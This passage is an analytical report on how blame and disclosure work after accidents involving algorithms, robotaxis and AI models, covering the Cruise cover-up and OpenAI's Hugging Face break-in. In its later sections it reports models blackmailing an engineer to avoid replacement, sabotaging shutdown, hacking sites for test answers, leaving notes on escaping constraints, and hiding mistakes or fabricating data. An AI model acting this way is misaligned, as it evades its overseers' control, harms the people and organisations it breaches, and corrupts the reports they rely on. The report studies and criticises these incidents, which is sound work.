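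The pay and discipline records matter because a person can sign a decision without having much control over it. The health news outlet STAT reported that UnitedHealth managers told clinical staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If that target applied to each patient, the reviewers had almost no discretion, and the company's distinction between a guide and a decision means little. If the target was an average over many patients, they had more discretion.

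The court also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using nH Predict in 2019. The increase suggests that the tool or the policies around it changed decisions, but not that the extra denials were wrong.

The case may never settle who was at fault for any patient's death. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), a filing from August, the families argue that the denials caused members to overpay for their insurance. UnitedHealth wants to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota had not yet decided whether the families could represent other patients when it reset the timetable in May (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

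### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of its air campaign against Iran, the United States struck a primary school in Minab. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that more than 170 people died, most of them pupils. The military was choosing targets with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that uses Anthropic's language model, Claude. The Decoder reports that the system suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

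Investigators considered whether AI was to blame for the strike. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. Futurism reported that officers had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error.

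Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explained how reviewers could have missed changes at the site. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared recent images with older ones. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times later reported that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not share information.

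These accounts agree, but they come largely from unnamed officials, who have reasons to protect the military's new tools. In June, Amnesty International USA complained that the Pentagon had still not finished its investigation or explained what part AI played. It also criticised Anthropic's chief executive for shifting blame to an unnamed "human" in the military. He had told Bloomberg that he did not know whether or how the company's software had helped select targets. The strike was not an AI accident if the software played no part, and the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* concludes that Claude was probably not the main cause.

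The phrase "human error" also doesn't specify which humans were at fault. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that even if AI did not create the bad intelligence, it sped up the decision based on it and left less time to check it. A thousand suggestions in a day is one every 86 seconds, though many people could have reviewed them at once. Commanders chose that pace. According to Amnesty, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and President Donald Trump had also cut the Pentagon's programmes for limiting civilian harm the year before. Blaming an analyst could shield these decision-makers as well as blaming the software would.

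### From one failure to every AI

Spillover is the spread of blame from one system or company to others of the same kind. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) tested it in *Algorithmic Transference*, in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In the first study, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision and half that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm or a person doing the same job in Kentucky was to make mistakes.

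| What participants read about | Expected error by another algorithm (1–7) | Expected error by another person (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security, nationally representative sample | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Unemployment fraud checks, technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Unemployment benefits | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same, after learning that states' systems differ | 4.64 | 4.45 |

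The gap is consistent but modest, between 0.5 and 0.9 points on a seven-point scale. People who worked in technology also showed it, as did people in another study who scored well on a test of AI knowledge. Longoni and her co-authors attribute it to how alike people think the members of each group are. In that study, participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another (5.60) than people doing the same job (4.46), and this difference accounted for most of the gap.

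The last row of the table is the best evidence for their explanation. The gap almost disappeared when the researchers told participants that different contractors had trained each state's system and that the systems had little in common. Participants in all of these comparisons read about a failure, so the gap could also reflect a general distrust of algorithms, but that distrust should have persisted despite the added information.

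Human oversight also removed the gap. Participants expected fewer errors from a second algorithm if a person would make the final decision (4.30) than if the algorithm decided alone (5.39). An agency that wants to reassure the public therefore has a reason to leave the final decision to a person. That person can also take the blame later, as Elish warned, and the agency can say, as UnitedHealth does, that the algorithm did not make the decision.

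Spillover affected what people said they would do. Some parents read that an algorithm had miscalculated family benefits in Michigan, and others read that a human had made the mistakes. The first group was less willing to apply for the same benefits in their own state if it used an algorithm, by about one point on a seven-point scale. A failure in one state could lead families elsewhere to miss out on money they are entitled to, although the researchers measured stated intentions, not actual applications.

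Moral judgments spread in a similar way. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had 720 participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. For about half of them, the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind, while for the rest it followed normal procedure. Participants then rated how likely assistants of that kind were to behave immorally. The misconduct raised the rating for chatbots from 2.74 to 3.93, and for human assistants from 2.67 to 3.49. The difference between the increases was not statistically significant.

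A second experiment, with 684 participants, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs and humans in general. Ezal's misconduct raised the rating of expected bad behaviour for AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, but the rating for humans barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15. Manoli and her co-authors call this a double standard, referring to how far opinions moved. Even after the misconduct, participants expected worse behaviour from humans than from AIs. The comparison is also uneven because most people have known many humans but few AI systems. Ezal also acted on purpose, so the result may not apply fully to accidents.

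Outside the laboratory, spillover is harder to separate from ordinary caution. After the Tempe crash in 2018, Nvidia, Toyota and the self-driving car company nuTonomy suspended their own road tests, according to Smith Brain Trust (2018), a publication of the University of Maryland's business school. Nvidia supplied chips for Uber's cars, so it had a technical reason to stop as well as a reputation to protect. Waymo said its own cars would have avoided the collision. This was probably a sensible reply, since stressing the differences between systems removed the spillover in Longoni's experiments, though it also served Waymo's interests. Arizona's governor also distinguished between companies, suspending only Uber.

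When customers blame AI in general for one company's failure, that company has less reason to be careful. Suppose a failure costs the industry $100 million in lost sales, spread among companies in proportion to their market share. If the company at fault has a tenth of the market, it loses $10 million and its competitors lose $90 million. If customers blamed only the company at fault, it would bear the whole loss. Blaming AI in general also helps the company by drawing attention away from its managers.

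### Blame as a diagnostic signal

Killoran and Park accept that blaming AI can let people escape responsibility, but they think dismissing the blame as irrational is a mistake. They compare the blame to telemetry, the measurements engineers use to monitor a machine from a distance. An AI system cannot be responsible for a harm, but people's reasons for blaming it may reveal what went wrong and which humans to investigate. Killoran and Park sort those reasons into three kinds.

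| Kind of blame | What people might say | What it suggests | Where to look for a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | Nobody has explained how the system reaches its results | Transparency and safeguards |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The system has taken decisions away from people | Human oversight |
| Condemnation | "The system put lives at risk" | Its use has crossed a moral boundary | The rules for using the system, as well as its design |

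They argue that older writing on scapegoating dates from a time when investigators could trace a computer's mistake to a particular bug. Modern systems are often too opaque for that. Aviation and medicine, they point out, rarely have complete explanations either, but still attach responsibility to people's decisions. Courts already ask who made which decisions and what duties they had. Sorting the blame is meant to help others ask the same questions.

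The UnitedHealth case fits Killoran and Park's categories well. A physician whose patient loses coverage might complain of being overruled, which is diminished control, and that complaint leads to questions about who set the reviewers' targets. The families first blamed an algorithm, and a court has now ordered the company to name the people behind it. The case is the best evidence for Killoran and Park's view, but it also shows the view's main weakness. The blame led to those people only because a judge could compel UnitedHealth to hand over documents it had resisted producing.

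Without such power, complaints often go to the institution at fault, which can treat them as a problem with the software. At Stanford, the managers themselves claimed ignorance when they called the algorithms complex. Killoran and Park warn against this kind of evasion, but their article creates no duty to investigate and names nobody to do it. In the BCG experiment, managers who assigned more accountability to the AI also found fewer errors in its work. Shifting fault to an AI can also hurt victims. Some of the mock jurors described earlier moved the AI's share of the fault to the victim once they learned that the AI could bear none.

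How much people blame an AI may also be a misleading signal. Joo's participants blamed an AI more when they perceived it as having a mind, and a name and a few hobbies were enough to suggest one. A company can influence that blame through its marketing, or by calling its models "misaligned", as OpenAI did after its models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An investigator who compared two accidents by how much people blamed the AI might partly be measuring how each company had described its product.

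Killoran and Park argue for their categories but have not tested them. Researchers could test them by collecting complaints about accidents whose causes investigators have already established, sorting the complaints into the three kinds without knowing those causes, and checking whether the kind of blame predicts the kind of failure. Minab would be a hard case because suspicion of AI led reporters and officials to ask useful questions about how the military chooses targets, but on the evidence so far the suspicion was mistaken about the cause.

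## Why companies disclose or conceal accidents

In the invented crash, the public learns about the supplier's email only if somebody releases it. Until then, the car maker can let people keep blaming the safety driver. Voluntary disclosure means publicizing an accident or a bad test result when no law requires it. A company considering it usually weighs the trouble it would cause against the risk that someone else will reveal the facts.

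### A simple model of the choice

Let D be the harm to a company from disclosing an accident, such as bad headlines, lost customers and lawsuits. Let C be the harm if it keeps quiet and the facts come out anyway. C includes everything in D, plus any penalty and loss of trust for hiding the accident. Let q be the chance that the facts come out. The expected harm from keeping quiet is qC, so disclosure is less harmful to the company when D is less than qC. The figures below are illustrations, not estimates.

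| D | C | q | Expected cost of silence (qC) | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.2 | 8 | Silence |
| 10 | 40 | 0.3 | 12 | Disclosure |
| 15 | 40 | 0.3 | 12 | Silence |
| 15 | 40 | 0.4 | 16 | Disclosure |

A company that discloses an accident loses D, while one that conceals it loses C if exposed, which happens with probability q. The expected losses are equal when q is D/C, or 0.25 if D is 10 and C is 40. If critics attack the company for what it admitted and raise D to 15, disclosure has the lower expected loss only when q exceeds 0.375. Critics would probably punish an exposed company for the same facts too. If that added 5 to C, the threshold would be 15/45, or about 0.33, still higher than 0.25. Regulators can encourage disclosure with larger penalties or more inspections, but if D is 15 and q is only 0.2, C must exceed 75.

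The model leaves out moral and legal duty. Managers may believe that the cyclist's family deserves the truth whatever the consequences for the company, and where the law requires a report, failing to make one is illegal as well as risky. The model also treats each accident as a single event, although the car maker will need the same agency's approval for its next test. An agency that catches a company hiding one error has reason to doubt its later reports.

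Because staff can leak, q rises with the number of people who know about the accident. If each of 20 employees independently has a 0.5% chance of telling a reporter, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. With 100 employees, it is about 39%. Managers can lower the risk by telling fewer colleagues, but then the engineers who could fix the fault may not hear about it.

Staying silent about an accident can be better for a manager even when disclosure would be better for the company. For example, a manager who ignored a supplier's email might lose their job if the email came out this month, while the company would bear most of the cost if it came out in two years.

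### Does telling first reduce blame?

Researchers call revealing damaging information before others do "stealing thunder", and they studied it in courtroom trials before companies. Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle (1993) gave mock jurors cases with damaging evidence, such as a defendant's earlier convictions. The evidence did less harm when the side it hurt raised it first, apparently because jurors then found that side more credible.

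Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) found that participants rated a company in a crisis as more credible when it broke the bad news itself, and that those who found it more credible thought the crisis was less severe. An-Sofie Claeys and Verolien Cauberghe (2012) found that an apology helped an organisation's reputation when someone else had broken the news, but made little difference when the organisation had broken it first.

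These results concern credibility, severity and reputation more than blame, so they only indirectly support the claim that telling first reduces blame. Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Kipling Williams (2003) found that telling first helped less when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to mock jurors. Arpan and Donnalyn Pompper (2003) found that telling first made an organisation's spokesperson more credible to journalists but also made them more interested in the story.

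More importantly for the model, the experiments compare a company that reveals its own bad news with one whose bad news someone else reveals. A company tempted to conceal an accident hopes that nobody will reveal it. The experiments suggest that D is smaller than C, but a company can accept that and still keep quiet if it thinks q is tiny.

### The Cruise crash

In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise at first disclosed only part of what had happened in a crash. General Motors (GM) owned about 80% of Cruise and had put more than $10 billion into it, according to Mathews (2024), who reconstructed the crash and its aftermath for *Fortune*. Cruise was expanding quickly. Some former employees told Mathews that the cars were not ready, though another said that Cruise had tested them thoroughly before launching its paid service.

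At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a woman entered a crossing in central San Francisco against the signal and stopped in the path of a Nissan. The driver hit her, throwing her in front of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car was programmed to move out of traffic after one. It pulled forward with the woman underneath, reached about 7 mph and dragged her some 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Police judged the Nissan driver "most at fault".

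The car could have gone much further, since its programming allowed it to travel up to 100 feet to find a safe place to stop, according to Luu's published notes on the law firm's report described below. It stopped early because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software attributed to a faulty sensor.

### What Cruise told reporters and officials

Much of what happened inside Cruise is public because the company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate and released the firm's report (Cruise, 2024). The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors.

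The first news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first, and its executives concentrated on correcting the story. One wrote that the company was "under siege". Staff showed reporters a slowed-down version of the video that ended before the robotaxi dragged her.

At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director told colleagues that the car had driven on after the collision, and he believed the woman was still underneath. More than 100 employees knew by morning. Senior leaders met at 6:45 a.m. and decided not to change the press statement or show reporters the full 45-second video. One employee told another that the leaders seemed inclined not to share the video "unless we're backed into a corner". Staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately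 after hitting her.

Cruise planned to treat officials differently, by playing them the full video and letting it "speak for itself". Notes from a preparatory meeting for the NHTSA briefing described the dragging as the "biggest issue", and staff drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it. But the internet connection faltered during the meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). None of the officials in those meetings asked about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. City transport, police and fire officials saw the video clearly that afternoon and asked about the dragging.

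The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, heard about the crash by telephone. According to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023), the Cruise employee who called said that the car had stopped on impact and did not mention what happened next. He maintains that he offered to show the video, but the analyst who took the call denied this in a sworn declaration.

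NHTSA received the full video within hours of its meeting, but the written report that Cruise filed about an hour later omitted the dragging. A second report, filed ten days after the crash, also omitted the dragging because nobody had told the paralegal who filed the report to add it.

The public learned about the dragging on 6 October, when *Forbes* quoted a city politician. The DMV asked for the full video four days later. Cruise staff debated whether to hand it over, and some raised legal concerns. On 13 October, they showed officials a nine-minute compilation that left out the clearest camera angles. The officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the full video the same day. At a meeting on 16 October, DMV and highway patrol officials accused the company of misleading them.

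Cruise's head of communications argued that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". He was probably right about the law, but under the model, silence was a poor choice because exposure was almost certain. Emergency crews had pulled the woman from under the car, several agencies were about to see the video, and one engineer warned colleagues that outsiders could work out from bystanders' footage that the car had moved.

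Anger at unfair blame therefore explains Cruise's conduct better than the kind of calculation in the model does. The early stories were wrong about who had hit the woman first, and the executives became absorbed in proving it. They came to treat the Nissan's part as the whole story and left out how their own car had made the accident worse.

### The suspension and the law firm's verdict

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Within days Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and it later recalled 950 of its driving systems for a software fix. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. By January 2024, 11 employees who had some part in the briefings had left, and Cruise had cut almost a quarter of its staff.

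Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, and called the suspension a self-inflicted wound. It did not find that employees had set out to mislead officials. Its best evidence was that Cruise had sent the full video to NHTSA and shown it to the city, which would make little sense if the company was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. But people at Cruise recalled hearing that there was relief after the DMV meeting because officials had not noticed the dragging, and one remembered the phrase "we dodged a bullet".

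The law firm worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. It could not establish which video the DMV had seen. It also missed some evidence because of the layoffs. Two remote operators had told a colleague soon after the crash what they saw that night, but both had lost their jobs by the time the lawyers learned of them. One declined an interview and the other did not reply.

Luu thinks that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would be, and that its habits clashed with those of industries where failures kill people. If that is right, other AI developers may have the same habits and discover the clash only after a serious accident.

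### Penalties for the crash and for the silence

Cruise paid for both its car's behaviour and its own, and it is possible to separate most of the consequences.

| Consequence | What it was for |
|---|---|
| Settlement with the injured woman, $8–12 million | The crash |
| Recall of 950 driving systems | The crash |
| Suspension by the DMV | Both |
| Utilities commission penalty, $112,500 | Concealment |
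| NHTSA penalty, $1.5 million, with at least two years of closer oversight | Concealment |
| Federal criminal fine, $500,000, with a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | Concealment |

Fortune (2024) reported the settlement, whose terms Cruise did not announce. The utilities commission imposed the maximum penalty of $7,500 a day for the 15 days Cruise withheld information, according to Kachwala and Shepardson (2024). Cruise had first offered $75,000. The commission did not have to show that Cruise meant to deceive, because leaving out essential facts was enough to break its rules.

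NHTSA penalised Cruise for incomplete crash reports, including the two that left out the dragging. Federal prosecutors also charged the company with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise admitted the charge in November 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion ten months earlier. Prosecutors can revive the case if Cruise fails to comply with the agreement. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, they counted the company's published internal investigation in its favour. Cruise therefore gained some legal benefit from being candid, even though it was late.

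The three fines for concealment total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the lowest estimate of the settlement. They were small for a company that had received more than $10 billion from GM, and losing the permit almost certainly cost it far more.

The DMV gave two reasons for the suspension, either of which might have been enough. It said the car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely when a pedestrian was involved, and that the company's omission had hindered its ability to judge their safety. The day before the suspension, a political consultant told Cruise that officials were furious because they believed they had not seen the full video. The DMV had let Cruise keep driving for three weeks after the crash, but this delay does not prove concealment was the main reason, because the DMV could not consider the dragging until it knew about it.

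Concealment also prolonged the danger. The day after the crash, engineers asked whether to take the cars off the road until they had a fix, and Vogt and his chief operating officer decided against it. Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers for three weeks with software that could keep a car moving after it had run someone over. Regulators might have decided differently if they had known all the facts.

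In December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. GM did not mention the crash in its statement. Losing a year in California must have made competing harder, but GM also expected to save more than $1 billion a year by restructuring Cruise, which was reason enough to end the funding.

Other companies can therefore draw opposite lessons from Cruise. Companies that think concealment destroyed it will expect a high C and disclose. Those that think one crash, which another driver started, was enough to ruin a robotaxi company will expect a high D and be more tempted to hide a crash of their own.

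### Anthropic's blackmail test

The case that did most to raise this worry about AI models involved no injuries. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card, a document that describes how a developer tested a model and what the tests found. In one test, the model worked inside an invented company and was told to consider the long-term consequences of its situation. It read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model frequently threatened to expose the affair if the engineer went ahead with the replacement.

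Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except to accept replacement or resort to manipulation. Many headlines gave little sense of this, saying the model "will scheme" or had "resorted to blackmail". People on social media also attacked Anthropic over another test, in which the model reported its users to the authorities for unethical conduct, and some said the results made them distrust the company.

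Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, praised Anthropic's openness but argued that the backlash could lead other developers to say less. In the model, bad press for candour raises D, the loss from disclosing. D matters more for a test result than for a crash, because a test leaves no victim, police report or wreckage to reveal the facts. If the chance of discovery (q) were 0.05 and the loss from being caught (C) were 40, the expected loss from silence would be only 2, and a few hostile headlines could push D above that.

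The evidence that the Anthropic headlines made developers disclose less is weak. Goldman points out that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and that Google published its document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. But those events took place in March and April 2025, before the headlines, so they show that some developers were already reluctant to disclose. OpenAI launched a public page of safety test results in the same month as the backlash, and in 2026 it disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face.

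Outside testers can also raise q once a model is on sale. Days after the Anthropic release, Palisade Research, a firm that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several developers in similar fictional companies. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The May headlines had linked this fault only to Anthropic, though its competitors' models shared it, because Anthropic had looked for the fault and published what it found.

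People who object to a model that blackmails do not necessarily object to the company disclosing the behavior, and buyers have good reason to want to know about it. But a communications department counting hostile headlines may not distinguish between the two objections. Disclosure may also have hurt Anthropic less than it would have hurt its competitors, because Anthropic sells itself partly on safety. One of its product leads told Goldman that the company wanted to put pressure on all developers to improve. A company that doesn't sell itself on safety has less to gain from disclosure, which is one argument for the reporting laws that now cover some serious incidents at the largest developers.

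### When lawsuits discourage research

A company that fears exposure can also avoid studying a danger, so that no study exists to be leaked or handed over in court.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that this fear has some basis. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, W. Kip Viscusi (2000) gave nearly 500 people eligible for jury service accounts of a car maker whose design had led to deaths. Jurors still awarded punitive damages against companies that had analysed the risk and the cost of reducing it beforehand. They tended to award more when the company's analysis had put a higher value on each life, apparently because they took that figure as a starting point.

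In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking experiment, participants still blamed the developer when it had skipped safety tests. In a real case, though, the victim has to prove that the company chose not to look for risks, and skipping a test leaves less evidence than writing a memo about a risk.

The most direct evidence comes from social media and virtual reality, not from AI accidents. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees gave the US Congress documents about the company's research on children's safety. They said Meta's lawyers began screening sensitive research, and sometimes blocking it, after former employee Frances Haugen leaked internal studies in 2021. They also said researchers were encouraged to involve lawyers so that legal privilege would keep their findings confidential. Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples and said it had approved nearly 180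 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., found that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers to remove or withhold findings about harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability.

One company's conduct cannot show how common the problem is, and Meta was responding to a leak and political pressure as well as lawsuits. Litigation also forces companies to disclose information. Lawyers for the Key Largo victims recovered crash data that Tesla had said it did not have, and a court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over records about its algorithm. Lawsuits expose research that companies have already done, but they also give companies a reason to do less of it in future.

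American law addresses a similar problem. To avoid discouraging repairs, the federal rules of evidence generally bar a victim from using a repair made after an accident to prove that a company was negligent or its product defective. Federal courts have mostly refused to give similar protection to a company's candid criticism of itself. If the invented crash reached a federal court, the victim's family probably could not rely on the car maker's decision to turn the alarm back on, but they could use the supplier's email.

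## How OpenAI handled disclosure after its models broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the test answers. Nobody at OpenAI intended this, so it was an AI accident. Because OpenAI had built the models and was running the test itself, there was no separate operator or customer to share the blame.

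OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in a day after discovering it, but it reportedly kept quiet for months about an incident at a German wiki. It also took four to six weeks to warn four Australian government agencies that its models had accessed their websites.

### The first week

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had reached some of the company's internal datasets and credentials, and that the company had told law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible or which model powered the agent. It guessed that somebody had either defeated the safeguards on a commercial model or used one that anybody can download, so readers that week would naturally have blamed a human hacker.

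OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, reports that a security alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and that they discovered the link to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It said that it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported, and that one of the models was an unreleased system more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

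OpenAI had little to gain from silence by then. Hugging Face held records of more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, and law enforcement had the case. In the model from the previous section, the chance that the facts would come out (q) was close to 1, which made disclosure less damaging than silence. A company committed to openness and a company that cared only about its own interests would have done the same, so OpenAI's speed is poor evidence of its motives.

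OpenAI and fifteen state attorneys general disagreed about who had caught the models. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first post that its own security team had discovered the activity. The attorneys general replied in a letter of 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) that OpenAI realized it was responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI's alert came three days after Hugging Face's notice.

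Some critics saw the admission as advertising. OpenAI titled its post as news of a partnership with Hugging Face and used the post to invite security teams to apply for access to its cyber tools. Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, joked that if he had committed a computer crime, lawyers would have written his press release. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes him calling the post "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He also said the law on AI-enabled hacking is unclear, because hacking a website is a crime when done knowingly and OpenAI may not have meant to attack anyone.

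OpenAI had worried about accusations of hype before. When it described problems with a different misaligned internal model earlier in July, it kept the news off its official account for that reason, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by a columnist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, made the opposite complaint, that too few people were willing to face the implications of the break-in.

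Hutchins had a point, because admitting that a model can break into another company also advertises how capable it is. But OpenAI could hardly have told the truth without doing so. If lawyers had written the statement, it would probably have attracted less mockery, and other companies would have learned much less about the danger.

### Five weeks of partial answers

The first post left out a great deal, and Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding more detail. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, had praised OpenAI's collaboration in the first post. Days later he called for "radical transparency" and asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical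 transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

At the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page technical account, to which OpenAI contributed. OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own post, Fortune (2026) noted. In one of them, it admitted that the models had also used four accounts on four other services during the break-in, and a few more during other tests.

Meanwhile, the public was learning about the incident from sources other than OpenAI. Reuters, citing unnamed people who knew the company's practices, reported that an agent had left notes on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The attorneys general quoted both points in their August letter. They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, to stop running tests of this kind until it could show that it controlled them, and to protect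 employees who reported wrongdoing.

A week later Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 28 other members of the House sent OpenAI a letter with 23 questions and a request to release its logs of the incident (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, five weeks after the admission. It disclosed that in late May one of its teams had noticed agents messaging each other and reaching the internet without permission. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident. It made repairs and resumed testing, and the break-in followed within days. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July incident did not appreciate what the other team had seen in May.

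Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation the same day. Casar (2026) was not satisfied with the investigation or with OpenAI's answer to his questions, which had arrived on 31 August, a week late. He objected that OpenAI had picked the investigators, supervised their access and given them only six days. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not look into the warning signs in May or the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's own network. He also complained that the attack was far larger than OpenAI had first suggested, with about 700 agents taking part, and listed nine questions that OpenAI had not answered.

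OpenAI reported the incident in instalments, and because each account was worse than the one before, the earlier ones came to look like understatement. OpenAI had called its July findings preliminary, and staying silent for five weeks would have been worse. But outsiders still cannot tell when the people who wrote the July posts learned about the May warnings, and that date matters more to the charge of concealment than any fact about the models.

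### The wiki, the senator and the new framework

In early September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki. OpenAI had reportedly known about the hijacking for months (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). The company has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

A small website is much less likely than Hugging Face to notice an intruder or attract reporters, so q would have looked low. It is not known whether anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way or whether staff thought the incident too minor to announce. Either way, OpenAI lost the chance to break the news itself, which made companies more credible in experiments on "stealing thunder". Researchers soon claimed to have found at least ten more sites that its agents had used.

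Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened his own investigation that month. He called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing to test its models after seeing them misbehave, and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Axios' *Scoop* reported his complaint that OpenAI had redacted important details. He also thought the outside investigators had seen too little, according to CyberScoop's *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had carried out an extensive investigation and published a detailed report.

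Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that OpenAI's management needed to take responsibility for the hacks. OpenAI had attributed them mostly to its models' "misalignment", although it also admitted to failures in its own safeguards. The attorneys general also blamed the people in charge, writing that OpenAI had "unleashed" the model. Almost no official blamed the technology alone.

On 16 September OpenAI announced how it would track, investigate and disclose misalignment, and published six new incidents on a dedicated web page. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, reports that all six involved unreleased models or training runs. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data. Another model used an access key left exposed online, failed to find the earnings figures it was looking for and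 made them up. OpenAI wrote that outsiders should be able to examine such evidence for themselves.

The framework improves on the handling of the wiki because it commits OpenAI to a procedure before the next incident. But OpenAI still decides what to publish. None of the six incidents was on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, and the list does not show how many others its staff considered and left out.

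### Australia and a hundred other organisations

In mid-August, while reviewing old training runs, OpenAI found that its models had accessed four Australian government websites without permission in June. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the dates OpenAI told each agency. The table compares them with the Hugging Face case.

| Affected organisation | When OpenAI found out | When OpenAI told it | Delay |
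|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 20 July | By 21 July | A day at most |
| Services Australia (Medicare statistics) | Mid-August | 10 September | About 4 weeks |
| Victorian Department of Health | Mid-August | 10 September | About 4 weeks |
| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Mid-August | 18 September | About 5 weeks |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Mid-August | 24 September | About 6 weeks |

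In the worst breach, a model looking for figures on spending on skin medicines took internal files and login credentials from Medicare. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach at a press conference in New York before OpenAI had named the agencies. At the end of September, OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have warned Australia sooner. It promised that a taskforce of local experts would propose better reporting rules by the end of the year.

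OpenAI disclosed quickly when the victim had already found the intruder and slowly when only OpenAI knew. That fits the model well, but there are innocent explanations. The Hugging Face break-in was an emergency, with agents still active inside OpenAI's network, while the Australian activity had ended weeks before anyone found it. OpenAI was also searching an enormous amount of data and may have wanted to be sure before warning anyone. Neither explanation accounts for the two weeks between its first and last warnings to Australian agencies.

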